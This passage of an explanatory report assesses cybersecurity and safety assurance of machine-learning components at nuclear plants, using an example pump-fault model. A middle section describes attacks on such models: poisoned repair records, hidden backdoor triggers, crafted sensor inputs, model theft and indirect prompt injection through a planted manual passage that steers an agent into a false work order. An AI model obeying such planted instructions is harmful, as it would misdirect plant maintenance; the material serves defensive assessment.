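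The water industry is the clearest example of the risks of weak checking. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated the 2018 law. Some were still using default passwords. In November 2023 attackers took over an internet-connected controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller reportedly also had a default password. Staff switched to manual operation and kept the water flowing.

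A sensible combination would use outcomes to decide what needs protection, then hold the operator to specific measures with dates. An American reactor's approved plan already works partly this way. Some basic measures are worth requiring everywhere without any analysis, such as changing default passwords, which no plausible assessment of a water system would recommend keeping.

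## Listing a learned component and the ways it can be attacked

An ordinary asset list describes equipment at the site. An attacker can also compromise a learned component before the operator installs it, by tampering with a supplier's computers or old maintenance records. The NRC says that AI and autonomous control may require new cybersecurity guidance. For now, a team has to fit learned components into rules designed for ordinary software.

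### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The most widespread use of learned models at American nuclear plants appears to be document search. Pacific Gas & Electric installed a search system in stages at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A company executive called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker" in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

Atomic Canyon, which built that system, launched a version for the whole North American fleet, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), in August 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NIVA has two working assistants. One answers questions using regulatory guides and industry standards, and the other finds reports of relevant events at other plants. Constellation Energy, which has the country's largest nuclear fleet, was already using NIVA at the launch, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry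 has a new AI tool* (2026). *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted.

NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant would suggest which equipment might have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but in August the developers were still working on it and hoped to begin a pilot later in the year.

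Operators also use models to monitor equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) covers current deployments of digital twins for this purpose, drawing on discussions with a large North American nuclear utility. A digital twin is a model that runs alongside real equipment and estimates its condition. Some twins learn from data and others use equations from physics, so a team cannot tell from the name alone whether a twin is a learned component.

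Work on safety equipment is at an earlier stage. The NRC has evaluated a learned detector that trains on sensor readings from normal operation and alerts staff when performance looks abnormal. The detector would support inservice testing, the periodic tests that show whether pumps and valves still work. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined similar monitoring for safety-related components in a report for the NRC. Both studies examine a possible use, which the NRC says the industry has "begun considering."

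Other power companies already use AI in decisions about generation. In *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, Larson (2026) reports savings of $20 million from dispatch (choosing how much each power station generates) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting.

Automatic control of reactors is still experimental. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically. A controller can do this with a fixed formula, so the test alone does not show that a learned model can run a reactor. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the Department of Energy includes using AI to automate reactor control. The agendas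 in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* also list autonomous operation of advanced reactors, but a workshop talk does not show that any plant has adopted it.

### How advice from the office reaches the plant

Most of the deployed systems only give advice, and many run on office computers. The assessment should include them because a wrong answer can affect the plant if people act on it, even though the one-way gateway stops the systems from sending anything there.

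If an attacker made the example plant's model rate a worn feedwater pump as healthy, the pump could run until it failed, even though no malicious message had entered the plant network and every technician had followed the work order correctly. The danger depends on what else would reveal the wear. If a bearing takes ten weeks to go from the first measurable wear to failure, and technicians measure its vibration with a hand-held meter every four weeks, they will have at least two chances to find the problem without the model. If the operator trusts the model enough to measure only every twelve weeks, there is a one-in-six chance that no measurement falls within those ten weeks. Measuring less often therefore makes an attack on the model more dangerous, even if the software stays the same.

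The same reasoning applies to document search. NIVA's answers include citations so that staff can check them. This helps protect against answers the model has made up, but it works less well against a false document, because the citation would lead the reader back to that document. An engineer who compares the answer with the original paper record might still notice the error.

### What the inventory entry has to contain

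For an ordinary program, the team can record the product, its version, its location and its connections. Those details do not pin down a learned model, because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that the developers' training process sets. Two servers can run the same version of the same program and give opposite predictions because their weights differ. The entry therefore needs at least the following:

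- the weights, with a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters it;
- the training data, where each part came from, and who decided which examples counted as faults;
- the training pipeline, including the code, the outside software libraries and the computers that ran them;
- the sensors that supply the model's inputs, and every computer that handles the readings on the way;
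- the route by which new weights arrive, and who can install them;
- the suppliers of the model, the data and the computing;
- the people and systems that use the output, and what they do with it.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the model file since the supplier issued it. The supplier could still have trained the model on tampered data, just as SolarWinds signed updates that already contained malicious code.

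A language model is trained on text and produces text. Developers call it an agent when it can also use other software to carry out tasks. An agent's entry has to list its tools, its accounts and the documents it can read. For example, an agent that drafts work orders needs an account in the maintenance system. If that account can also close work orders, anyone who gains control of the agent can cancel a repair. The team should therefore record what the account can do, which may be more than the agent normally does.

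The list of suppliers can be long, as it is for NIVA. Its FERMI models were trained on 53 million pages of nuclear documents, using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Atomic Canyon's platform connects the models to a plant's own servers. FERMI is an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. It does not write answers, so an operator would also need to know which language model does and who supplies it. Austin shows a design that can also connect to outside tools, and each connection needs its own line in the entry.

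In the project, partner organisations keep control of their own data and infrastructure, which should make it harder for an intruder at one company to reach another's records. But many plants would still receive the same models from the same company, so a harmful update could affect many of them at once. Checking a result against a neighbouring plant's model might then only produce the same wrong answer.

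### The ways in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary classification published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. It leaves ordinary break-ins to other classifications. This limit matters because someone who controls the server running the pump-fault model can simply change the result on the planners' screen.

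#### Poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. For the earlier program that uses only vibration readings, the highest reading from a pump that kept running was 3 millimetres per second, and the lowest from a pump that failed was 7. If training puts the warning line halfway between them, the line is at 5.

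An attacker with access to the repair records relabels two failures, at 7 and 8, as successful runs. The next failure in the records is at 10, so the warning line moves to 9. A pump vibrating at 7 no longer triggers a warning, although a pump has failed at that level before.

An attacker who cannot change the record of which pumps failed may still be able to change the readings. NIST calls this kind of attack clean-label poisoning, because the attacker does not control the labels. Raising the healthy pump's reading from 3 to 6 would move the line from 5 to 6.5.

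Real models use far more data, so one altered record usually matters less. But nuclear plants try hard to prevent pump failures, so a model may have thousands of hours of normal operation to learn from and only a handful of failures. Altering one of those few failure records could matter much more, so they deserve protection far out of proportion to their number.

An attacker with access to the trained model can alter its weights directly instead of tampering with the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning and lists it among supply-chain attacks, since a supplier may deliver a model that someone has already changed.

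#### Hidden triggers

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a hidden trigger. For example, the attacker might add training examples in which a bearing temperature repeats the same value five times, and label them all healthy. The model learns to rate any pump with that pattern as healthy. It works normally otherwise, so it can pass an accuracy test that does not include the pattern.

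Vassilev and colleagues found that backdoor attacks were the only ones in the literature that needed control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. This gives the operator two chances to stop the attack. However, a supplier's employee who can alter the training code may be able to plant the backdoor without touching the plant's records, though they would still have to make the pattern that triggers it appear in the live readings.

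#### Crafted inputs

An evasion attack changes the model's inputs without changing the model. The attacker looks for small changes, such as a slightly lower vibration reading and a slightly higher temperature, that cause a large error. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal details and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of these, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge.

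The one-way gateway protects the pump-fault model less than it protects the plant. The data historian is on the office side, so an intruder there can alter readings after they have left the plant. The control room would still show the correct values. Comparing the historian's readings with a sample taken directly from the plant could reveal the changes, as long as the sample does not pass through the same office computers.

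#### Theft

An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights or by querying it enough to build an imitation, which NIST calls model extraction. The theft alone does not affect the plant, but it lets the attacker test thousands of altered inputs in private and use only the one that works. Limiting queries to the real model therefore gives little protection after a theft.

An attacker can also extract information about a model's training data. NIST describes attacks that reconstruct training examples or determine whether a particular record was used in training. A plant's records might show which equipment has been unreliable, which could help an attacker choose a target.

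#### Instructions in documents

Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they work on as text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document that the model will later read. For example, a passage in a pump manual might say that the manufacturer requires the pump to be replaced immediately and that the agent should order a new one. The attacker needs a way to get the passage into the agent's document library, but does not need an account on the agent's server.

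NIST lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because an instruction planted in material the system reads could stop it from working, change its answers or make it disclose information. The possible harm depends largely on the system's tools. A search assistant might give a bad answer, while an agent with a maintenance account might create a false work order.

Widely used machine-learning methods have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Many defences have only been shown to work in tests, and a new form of attack could defeat them. It therefore makes sense to start with ordinary controls on the data, files and accounts in the inventory, where operators have more experience of what works.

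### What experiments show

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four learned models of a heat exchanger. Each model received 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. From these it predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. All four models had errors of about 1.5% or less on ordinary test data.

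The simulated attacker did not know the models' internal details but could query them repeatedly. Each altered input had to stay within its normal physical range. An attack took about two minutes on a graphics processor. By altering up to three inputs, the attacker caused an error of at least 30% in 94.5% of 310 test cases for the most vulnerable model. It did so in 13.1%, 22.6% and 25.2% of cases for the other three models. Random changes of the same kind succeeded in only 1% of cases against the most vulnerable model, so the attacker's success against that model came mostly from its search for effective changes.

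The four models had similar accuracy despite these differences, which is the most useful result for an assessment team. An operator who chose among them by ordinary test error would have had no reason to avoid the weakest one.

The experiment assumes that the attacker can already change the sensor readings, so it does not show how easily someone could carry out the attack at a plant. Requiring each reading to stay within its normal range is also a fairly weak physical constraint. In the training data, heat varied smoothly along the wall, while attacks on the most vulnerable model often changed a few points near one end. Comparing neighbouring readings might reveal the jump, although each value is within its normal range. Even a perfect simulation would give a wrong answer from false readings, so not all of the error comes from the learned model.

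Attacks designed for the most vulnerable model succeeded against the others only 2% to 6% of the time. An attacker who practised on the wrong model would probably fail, which makes stealing the target model more useful to an attacker.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a language-model agent that decides how urgently a machine needs maintenance. The agent received a prediction of the machine's remaining life, read passages from a library of manuals and issued a maintenance order. The main tests used simulated data from aircraft engines. Attackers could add false passages to the library, alter the sensor data, or both.

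In one example, an engine's predicted remaining life was between about 42 and 98 operating cycles, which called for an inspection. A false service bulletin led the agent to order immediate maintenance instead. The order still gave the predicted life correctly, so checking that number alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

When the agent had a defence in its instructions but no independent check on its decisions, false passages produced the attacker's chosen decision in 29% of cases, and altered sensor data did so in 54%. The attackers could use the agent but did not know the settings of the monitoring system that the researchers were developing. However, the researchers prepared the sensor attack by maximising the prediction model's error on training data, which a real attacker could do only with access to the model or a good substitute. They limited the size of each change but did not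 require the altered readings to be consistent with one another, as a real engine's would be.

The sensor attack had the higher success rate, so an assessment of an agent's security should not consider only suspicious text. These rates come from one agent and one set of attacks, so an operator should not use them as the probability that an attack would succeed at a plant.

Stricter physical constraints can make attacks harder. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that false measurements from a power grid must also satisfy the laws that relate voltages and flows, or conventional checks will reject them. It found that methods designed to fool image classifiers may fail against models that detect false grid data. An attacker who changes one flow measurement usually has to change several others to match, whereas almost any pixel in an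 image can be changed on its own.

Attackers may be able to learn such relationships without an engineer's help. If two meters on the same pipe always agree, recordings of normal operation will show that their difference stays near zero. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses this idea to find combinations of readings that stay nearly constant, then searches for attacks that preserve them. The method had a success rate of 91.2% on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, but only 25.6% on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. Physical constraints can therefore help as a defence, but a team has to test how much they help with its own equipment. The team should also assume that someone who has copied the historian's records knows what normal operation looks like.

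### The entry for the pump-fault model

The example plant's model estimates which of three main feedwater pumps will need repair within the next eight weeks. The team writes this entry:

| Item | What the team records | Main way to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Four maintenance planners receive a weekly ranking of the pumps | Change the ranking after the model produces it |
| Program | Prediction software on an office server, at Level 1 | Break into the server |
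| Weights | One file, with its version, date and hash | Replace or copy the file |
| Training data | Six years of readings, with repair records that identify 11 failures | Alter the failure records |
| Training pipeline | The supplier's code, open-source libraries and rented cloud computers | Insert a hidden trigger |
| Inputs | Vibration, bearing temperature, flow and motor current, through the gateway and historian | Alter readings in the historian |
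| Update route | The supplier sends new weights every three months, and a plant engineer installs them | Send altered weights |
| Suppliers | The model company, its cloud provider and the contractor that enters repair records | Compromise a supplier or bribe an employee |
| Tools and accounts | Read-only access to the historian, with no access to work orders | Steal the account to copy plant data |

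The employees of the contractor that types in the repair records decide which events the model is trained to classify as failures. Writing the entry brings out this influence, which a network drawing would not show because the contractor has no connection to the model. Only 11 failures are on record, so two false entries would change 18% of them.

The model does not meet the 15-minute test for balance-of-plant equipment, because a wrong ranking would take weeks to cause a shutdown. It performs no protected function and cannot send commands to the plant. Technicians also measure the pumps' vibration by hand every four weeks. The team therefore decides that the model is not a critical digital asset. It records the hand measurements as one of its reasons, so that the operator will know to review the classification if someone later proposes to stop the measurements.

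A stricter team could argue that the model supports a critical system because it influences when the feedwater pumps get repaired. That would make it a critical digital asset in the balance-of-plant category. But a server on the business network does not meet the conditions for that category's lighter protection, so the operator might have to move it or protect it more heavily. A team that chooses the narrower reading should base that choice on the model's slow effect and the independent measurements, not on the inconvenience of the stricter reading.

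The NRC has proposed a separate way to decide how much scrutiny a condition-monitoring system needs. It considers the equipment's importance to safety, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a wrong output could cause, and how well proven the technology is. The pump-fault model would get a mixed result. The main feedwater pumps are not formally classified as safety equipment, and a wrong output leads to a wrong maintenance decision rather than a direct malfunction. But prediction is harder to check than description, and the method may be new to the plant. The approach was not written to identify critical digital assets, but its questions help show when a model's role has changed.

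### When the model starts to propose setpoints

The operator now also wants the model to propose a new target for the water level in the steam generators when a pump is wearing out, so that the pump can run under less strain until the next repair. Control-room staff will read the proposal and type the target into the feedwater controller.

The controller normally holds the level at 50% of its measuring range, and the protection system shuts the reactor down at 20%. A target of 15% would cause a shutdown within minutes. Staff would probably reject such an unusual target, so a careful attacker might propose 30% with a convincing explanation about bearing wear. The plant would keep running, but a smaller disturbance would then be enough to shut it down.

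The model is now a critical digital asset because a wrong output, if staff accepted it, could cause an unplanned shutdown within 15 minutes. The team may not assume that staff will catch the mistake.

Other changes in the model's job would give different results:

| What the model does | Classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the main feedwater pumps for repair | Not a CDA, with documented reasons | A wrong ranking acts slowly, and technicians take independent measurements |
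| Decides whether auxiliary feedwater pumps can skip their periodic tests | CDA, direct | A safety pump could stay faulty, unnoticed, until an accident |
| Proposes feedwater setpoints to control-room staff | CDA, balance of plant | A wrong value could shut the reactor down within minutes |
| Sends feedwater setpoints straight to the controller | CDA, balance of plant | The same harm could occur with nobody reading the value first |

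Using the model on the auxiliary pumps looks like a small change, since it would still monitor pumps and give advice, but it could make a false report of pump health harder to detect. These pumps stand idle until the plant loses its normal feedwater, so there may be no noise, heat or falling water level to reveal the error.

Reclassifying the model also affects the equipment around it. If the model stays on the office network, the historian supports a critical digital asset and becomes one itself. The operator could instead move the model to Level 3, beside the feedwater controller, and connect it directly to the plant's sensors. An intruder on the office network could then no longer alter the model's live inputs, and the historian could stay off the critical list if nothing else on that list depended on it.

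The supplier's new weights would still have to enter the plant every three months, probably on portable media. The kiosk scans for malicious software and could miss a poisoned weights file, which may contain only numbers. The operator would need the supplier to show which data and code produced the file, and would have to protect the repair records at the contractor's office as carefully as the server in the plant.

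## Judging a component whose behaviour cannot be fully specified

The supplier of the pump-fault model can provide its data, its code and a file with a matching hash to show where the weights came from. The model may still be wrong about a pump, so the operator also needs evidence of how it will behave. The usual way of getting this evidence for safety software only partly works for such a model.

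### Where the chain of evidence breaks

Engineers accept conventional safety software by tracing each requirement through the design and the code to a test. The example plant's protection system must shut the reactor down when at least two of its four level channels read below 20%. The designers turn this into four comparisons and a vote, and programmers write a few lines of code for each. Testers then try all 16 combinations of low and normal channels, 11 of which should cause a shutdown, along with readings just above and below 20%. A reviewer can trace forward from the requirements to find any that were never implemented, or back from the code to find any that no requirement calls for, which may be a mistake or something an attacker planted.

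The pump-fault model has to identify pumps that will need repair within eight weeks. Nobody can write down the right answer for every combination of vibration, temperature, flow and motor current, so the designers have no complete requirement. They train the model on six years of records, which become the specification. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator, ONR, the chain breaks at this step, between the requirement and the design. Adelard adds that if engineers could state the correct behaviour for every input, they could probably do the job without AI.

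Reviewers can still check the code that combines the inputs with the weights, and automated analysis can prove that it will not crash. But the same code runs whatever the weights are, so reviewers will not find a model's hidden trigger by reading it. A learned model is also harder to correct than ordinary software. A programmer who finds a limit of 2% where the requirement is 20% changes one number. If the pump model misses one kind of bearing wear, the supplier has to retrain it, which may alter its answers about every other kind, and the operator has to repeat all the tests.

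British operators normally support a computer-based safety system with evidence that its developers followed good practice at every stage, and with an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard finds both kinds of evidence weaker for learned components. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and independent checks on a trained model are often limited to testing it from the outside.

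### What a clean test record proves

A fixed model usually gives the same answer to the same input, so its failures are random only because the inputs it receives from the plant are. A demand is an occasion on which the model has to give the right answer. Let p be the probability that a demand brings an input the model gets wrong.

The model passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. The testers decide how much luck they want to rule out, call that probability a, and find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only that often:

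(1 − p)ⁿ = a, so p = 1 − a^(1/n) ≈ −ln(a)/n

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3, so after n demands without a failure, the testers can put the failure probability below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 takes about 30. If one demand fails, the 1 in 10,000 bound takes about 47,000 demands in total. The 95% describes the test, not the model, and means that a component worse than the bound would pass less than 5% of the time.

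Testing a protection system on 30,000 demands is practical because a computer can feed it one simulated accident a minute and finish in three weeks. Nobody has an equally good simulator of pump wear. The example plant's three pumps have produced 11 failures in six years, and at that rate 30,000 failures would take more than 16,000 years.

Readings taken an hour apart from the same worn bearing are nearly the same test repeated, so a supplier cannot count six years of hourly readings from three pumps as over 150,000 independent demands. If the model had caught all 11 failures without training on them, the testers could say only that it misses fewer than about 24% of failures. The operator cannot make that claim because the model did train on them.

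The bound also requires that someone knows the right answer to each test, that the tests contain the plant's conditions in realistic proportions, and that the model stays the same. If the model receives new weights every three months, the count restarts each time. Adelard mostly assumes that a model stops learning before it enters service, because the operator would otherwise have to show that every possible later change was safe.

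### Why the bound does not cover attack

Suppose a small region of possible inputs produces a dangerous answer, and the plant enters that region once in a million demands. The chance that a test of 30,000 demands misses the fault is (1 − 0.000001)^30,000, or about 97%.

The fault hardly matters if nobody is attacking the plant, because it adds only one in a million to the failure probability. But an attacker who can alter the readings can send the inputs that trigger it, and the model then fails every time. Testers would need about three million demands for a 95% chance of finding this region of inputs, and the model may have many smaller ones.

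In the heat-exchanger experiment described earlier, a deliberate search fooled the most vulnerable model far more often than random changes did. Testers should run the same kind of search, because any weakness they find is real. If they find nothing, they know only that one search method failed within its time limit. They cannot turn that into a probability without knowing how an attacker would search. A claim of "1 in 10,000" for a learned component should therefore always include the condition that nobody has tampered with its inputs.

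### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a very small model computes a wear score from the vibration v, in millimetres per second, and the bearing temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and warns when the score is above 5:

score = max(0, v − 3) + 0.1 × max(0, T − 60)

For vibration between 6.8 and 7.2 and temperature between 78 and 82, the lowest score is 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6. The model therefore warns at every point in that region, including any point an attacker might choose. If the engineers widen the ranges to 6–8 for vibration and 70–90 for temperature, the lowest score drops to 3 + 1 = 4. The proof then fails, and the engineers get a counterexample, since the model gives no warning at a vibration of 6 and a temperature of 70.

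A real neural network feeds hundreds or millions of such "max" terms into one another. Each term can be zero or positive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of zero and positive terms, and a verification tool must rule out most of these many at a time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, each with five inputs. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left.

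Tools have since handled much larger networks. In 2022 the annual competition for neural-network verifiers added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, although the test problems for it concerned small changes to particular images. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights. Specifying what to prove about them is also hard, because nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, "a harmful maintenance order".

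A pump-fault model with a handful of inputs could be small enough to verify, but choosing what to prove is difficult. The engineers could require that a higher vibration reading never lowers the wear score when the other inputs stay the same. Proving this would rule out some hidden triggers, but not the poisoned model described earlier, whose warning line was too high, because its warnings still become more likely as vibration rises.

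The proof also assumes that the readings are true, and it covers only one set of weights. The operator must check that the installed file is the one the engineers verified, and ask for a new proof with every update. Even with those limits, formal verification guarantees, as random testing cannot, that an attacker who stays inside the proven region cannot make the model break the proven rule.

### Knowing when the evidence no longer applies

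Every test or proof covers only some conditions. A component's operating envelope is the range of inputs and plant states for which it has been shown to work. If the pump model's records come almost entirely from full-power operation, they don't support its rankings during a month at 60% power. Fitting a different impeller, the rotating part that moves the water, could also take a pump outside the envelope, because the pump's normal vibration might change.

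People can use a model outside its envelope without changing any software. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might be tempted to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ and a missed fire would be more serious.

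The plant therefore needs a way to notice unfamiliar inputs. Checking each reading against its normal range is easy, but it misses odd combinations. A high motor current and a low flow may each be normal even if they have never occurred together. More sensitive detectors compare the whole pattern with the training data, but they raise false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of hourly readings, planners will get about 88 false alarms a year for each pump, and will probably start ignoring them.

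The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor that reviewed the NRC's rules, also wanted designs to identify abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For the pump model, the software can simply show no ranking when the readings look unfamiliar, and the planners go back to the hand measurements.

An envelope check will catch a careless attacker, but one who has copied the historian's records can choose false readings that resemble past data. If the detector is itself a learned component, the operator has to ask the same questions about it.

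### What explanations are good for

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular output, often by estimating how much each input contributed. In the small wear model, at a vibration of 7 and a temperature of 80, vibration contributes 4 points and temperature 2. If a warning depended mostly on temperature, a planner could have someone check the thermometer.

That explanation is exact because the model adds two terms. In a large network the inputs interact, so the explanation is an approximation and can be wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some popular explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture, so their explanations could not have depended much on what the models had learned.

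Explanations are most useful during development. They might reveal, for example, that a model relies on the date because most recorded failures happened in winter. They do not limit how often the model fails, and a convincing explanation may make planners trust a wrong ranking. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis described the regulations as fairly flexible, but said that verifying explainability was "a little more nuanced".

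### Putting the pieces into an assurance case

None of these methods is enough alone. An assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each step, shows how they fit together and what is still missing. The operator of the example plant might start from the claim that using the model to rank the main feedwater pumps makes an unplanned shutdown no more likely than the old inspection schedule did. It could support that with narrower claims:

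| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises most bearing wear at full power | Tests on failures it did not train on, including some from similar pumps elsewhere | Pumps at the other plants wear differently |
| Higher vibration never lowers the wear score | Formal proof | The supplier changes the weights without a new proof |
| Planners find out when conditions are unfamiliar | Tests of the detector on part-power records | Conditions change too slowly for the detector to notice |
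| Technicians find wear that the model misses | Hand measurements every four weeks | Someone reduces the measurements |
| The plant runs the weights that the engineers tested | Comparison of hashes | An intruder changes the result after the model produces it |

The argument depends mostly on the hand measurements, which don't involve machine learning. This is in line with Adelard's general advice that developers study the whole arrangement of people, data, software and equipment before concentrating on the model. Adelard also calls for research to turn general principles into detailed claims and to find out which of those claims vendors' evidence can support. The NRC has shown some interest in this kind of work. The agenda for an NRC symposium in March 2026 included Richard Hawkins of the University of York, which has published a step-by-step method for machine-learning assurance cases.

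People can write an impressive assurance case for something dangerous. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The last column of the table is a partial remedy, and it works best if someone independent of the supplier fills it in.

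### What the nuclear regulators accept

In 2023, American nuclear rules did not explicitly mention AI. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues concluded in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI would still have to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control because it runs on digital equipment. At the time, nuclear plants used AI only outside safety-related systems.

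The joint paper of September 2024 describes principles and sets no requirements. The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems testing alone cannot give significant assurance. The 3/n bound does limit the failure probability, but only if the tests are independent, occur in realistic proportions and have known answers. Hardly anyone can show this for a model that reads video or text. Where these conditions do hold, the regulators' statement seems too broad, at least for accidental failures.

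They advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and getting reliability from the surrounding design, not from the AI component. They sort uses by how much the AI does on its own and how much a failure would matter. A significant failure is worst when people have no time to check the output. They also warn about indirect effects. An AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could cause more turbine trips, and so more demands on the reactor's protection system. The example plant's pump-fault model could do the same.

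NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has a scale of autonomy that fits the example plant well:

- Level 1 covers advice that would not affect safety, security or control.
- Level 2 covers recommendations that could affect them, but that a person vets and carries out.
- Level 3 covers decisions the machine makes under human supervision.
- Level 4 has no human intervention.

A model that proposes feedwater setpoints is at Level 2, and one that sends them to the controller while staff watch is at Level 3. The pump ranking is at Level 1 only if the assessment correctly found that a wrong ranking could not affect safety, so the operator cannot use the level as a reason to skip the assessment.

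In October 2024 the NRC published the Southwest Research Institute's review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides were written for work done by a person. Others concern AI-based calculations, tests before a plant starts up, and the training of operators whose role has changed. Few regulations conflict with AI directly. Those that do include requirements that models of emergency core cooling and of how easily metal fractures be based on physics.

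"Generally sufficient" is easy to misread because the reviewers asked separately whether each guide left room for AI and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating it. If a guide allows AI but gives too little help in evaluating it, an operator can propose a learned component, but neither the operator nor the regulator knows what evidence is enough. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. The working group preferred options such as a single guide for all uses of AI or a desk guide for staff. It was less keen on new regulations, rewriting the existing guides one by one, or relying on standards from professional societies.

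Cybersecurity guidance is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the NRC invited bids for a study of AI at operating and new reactors, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*. The contractor would list current and planned uses, compare their risks with the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, and draft a framework for assessing them. The contract was capped at $250,000, a small budget for such a broad subject. It is unclear whether the NRC has awarded it.

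The British position is somewhat more open to learned components. UK law requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, so an operator can weigh the risk a learned component adds against the risk it removes. In May 2026, ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month project in which regulators and companies examined two possible uses of AI to classify images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with the existing framework. ONR also wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance, and suggests that operators may need extra protection while they gain experience with a new system.

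This is encouraging for developers, but the evidence is limited. The project covered two uses, ONR was judging its own framework, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. A separate team would assess any real application. Adelard (2026), a companion to the consultancy's longer study, sets out the research that the firm thinks should come before wider use.

### International standards and the EU AI Act

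The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a series on good practice and technical advances. Like the agency's security guidance, it is not binding.

The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. The second needs additional methods to make up for what cannot be shown using those standards, and no adequate methods are known for the third. These classes help developers describe their problem but don't define what a component must achieve to be accepted. In 2024, the three nuclear regulators thought agreed standards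 for nuclear AI were unlikely to arrive soon.

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its "high-risk" category includes AI used as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The supplier of such a system must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. The Act does not set a maximum failure probability, and the supplier can generally assess its own compliance.

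If the example plant were in the EU, its pump ranking would probably fall outside the category, because the hand measurements keep a wrong ranking from endangering anyone. It would be much harder to exclude a model whose output determined whether the plant could skip tests of its auxiliary feedwater pumps.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and the member governments backed those dates during 2026.

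### Should the highest safety class stay closed?

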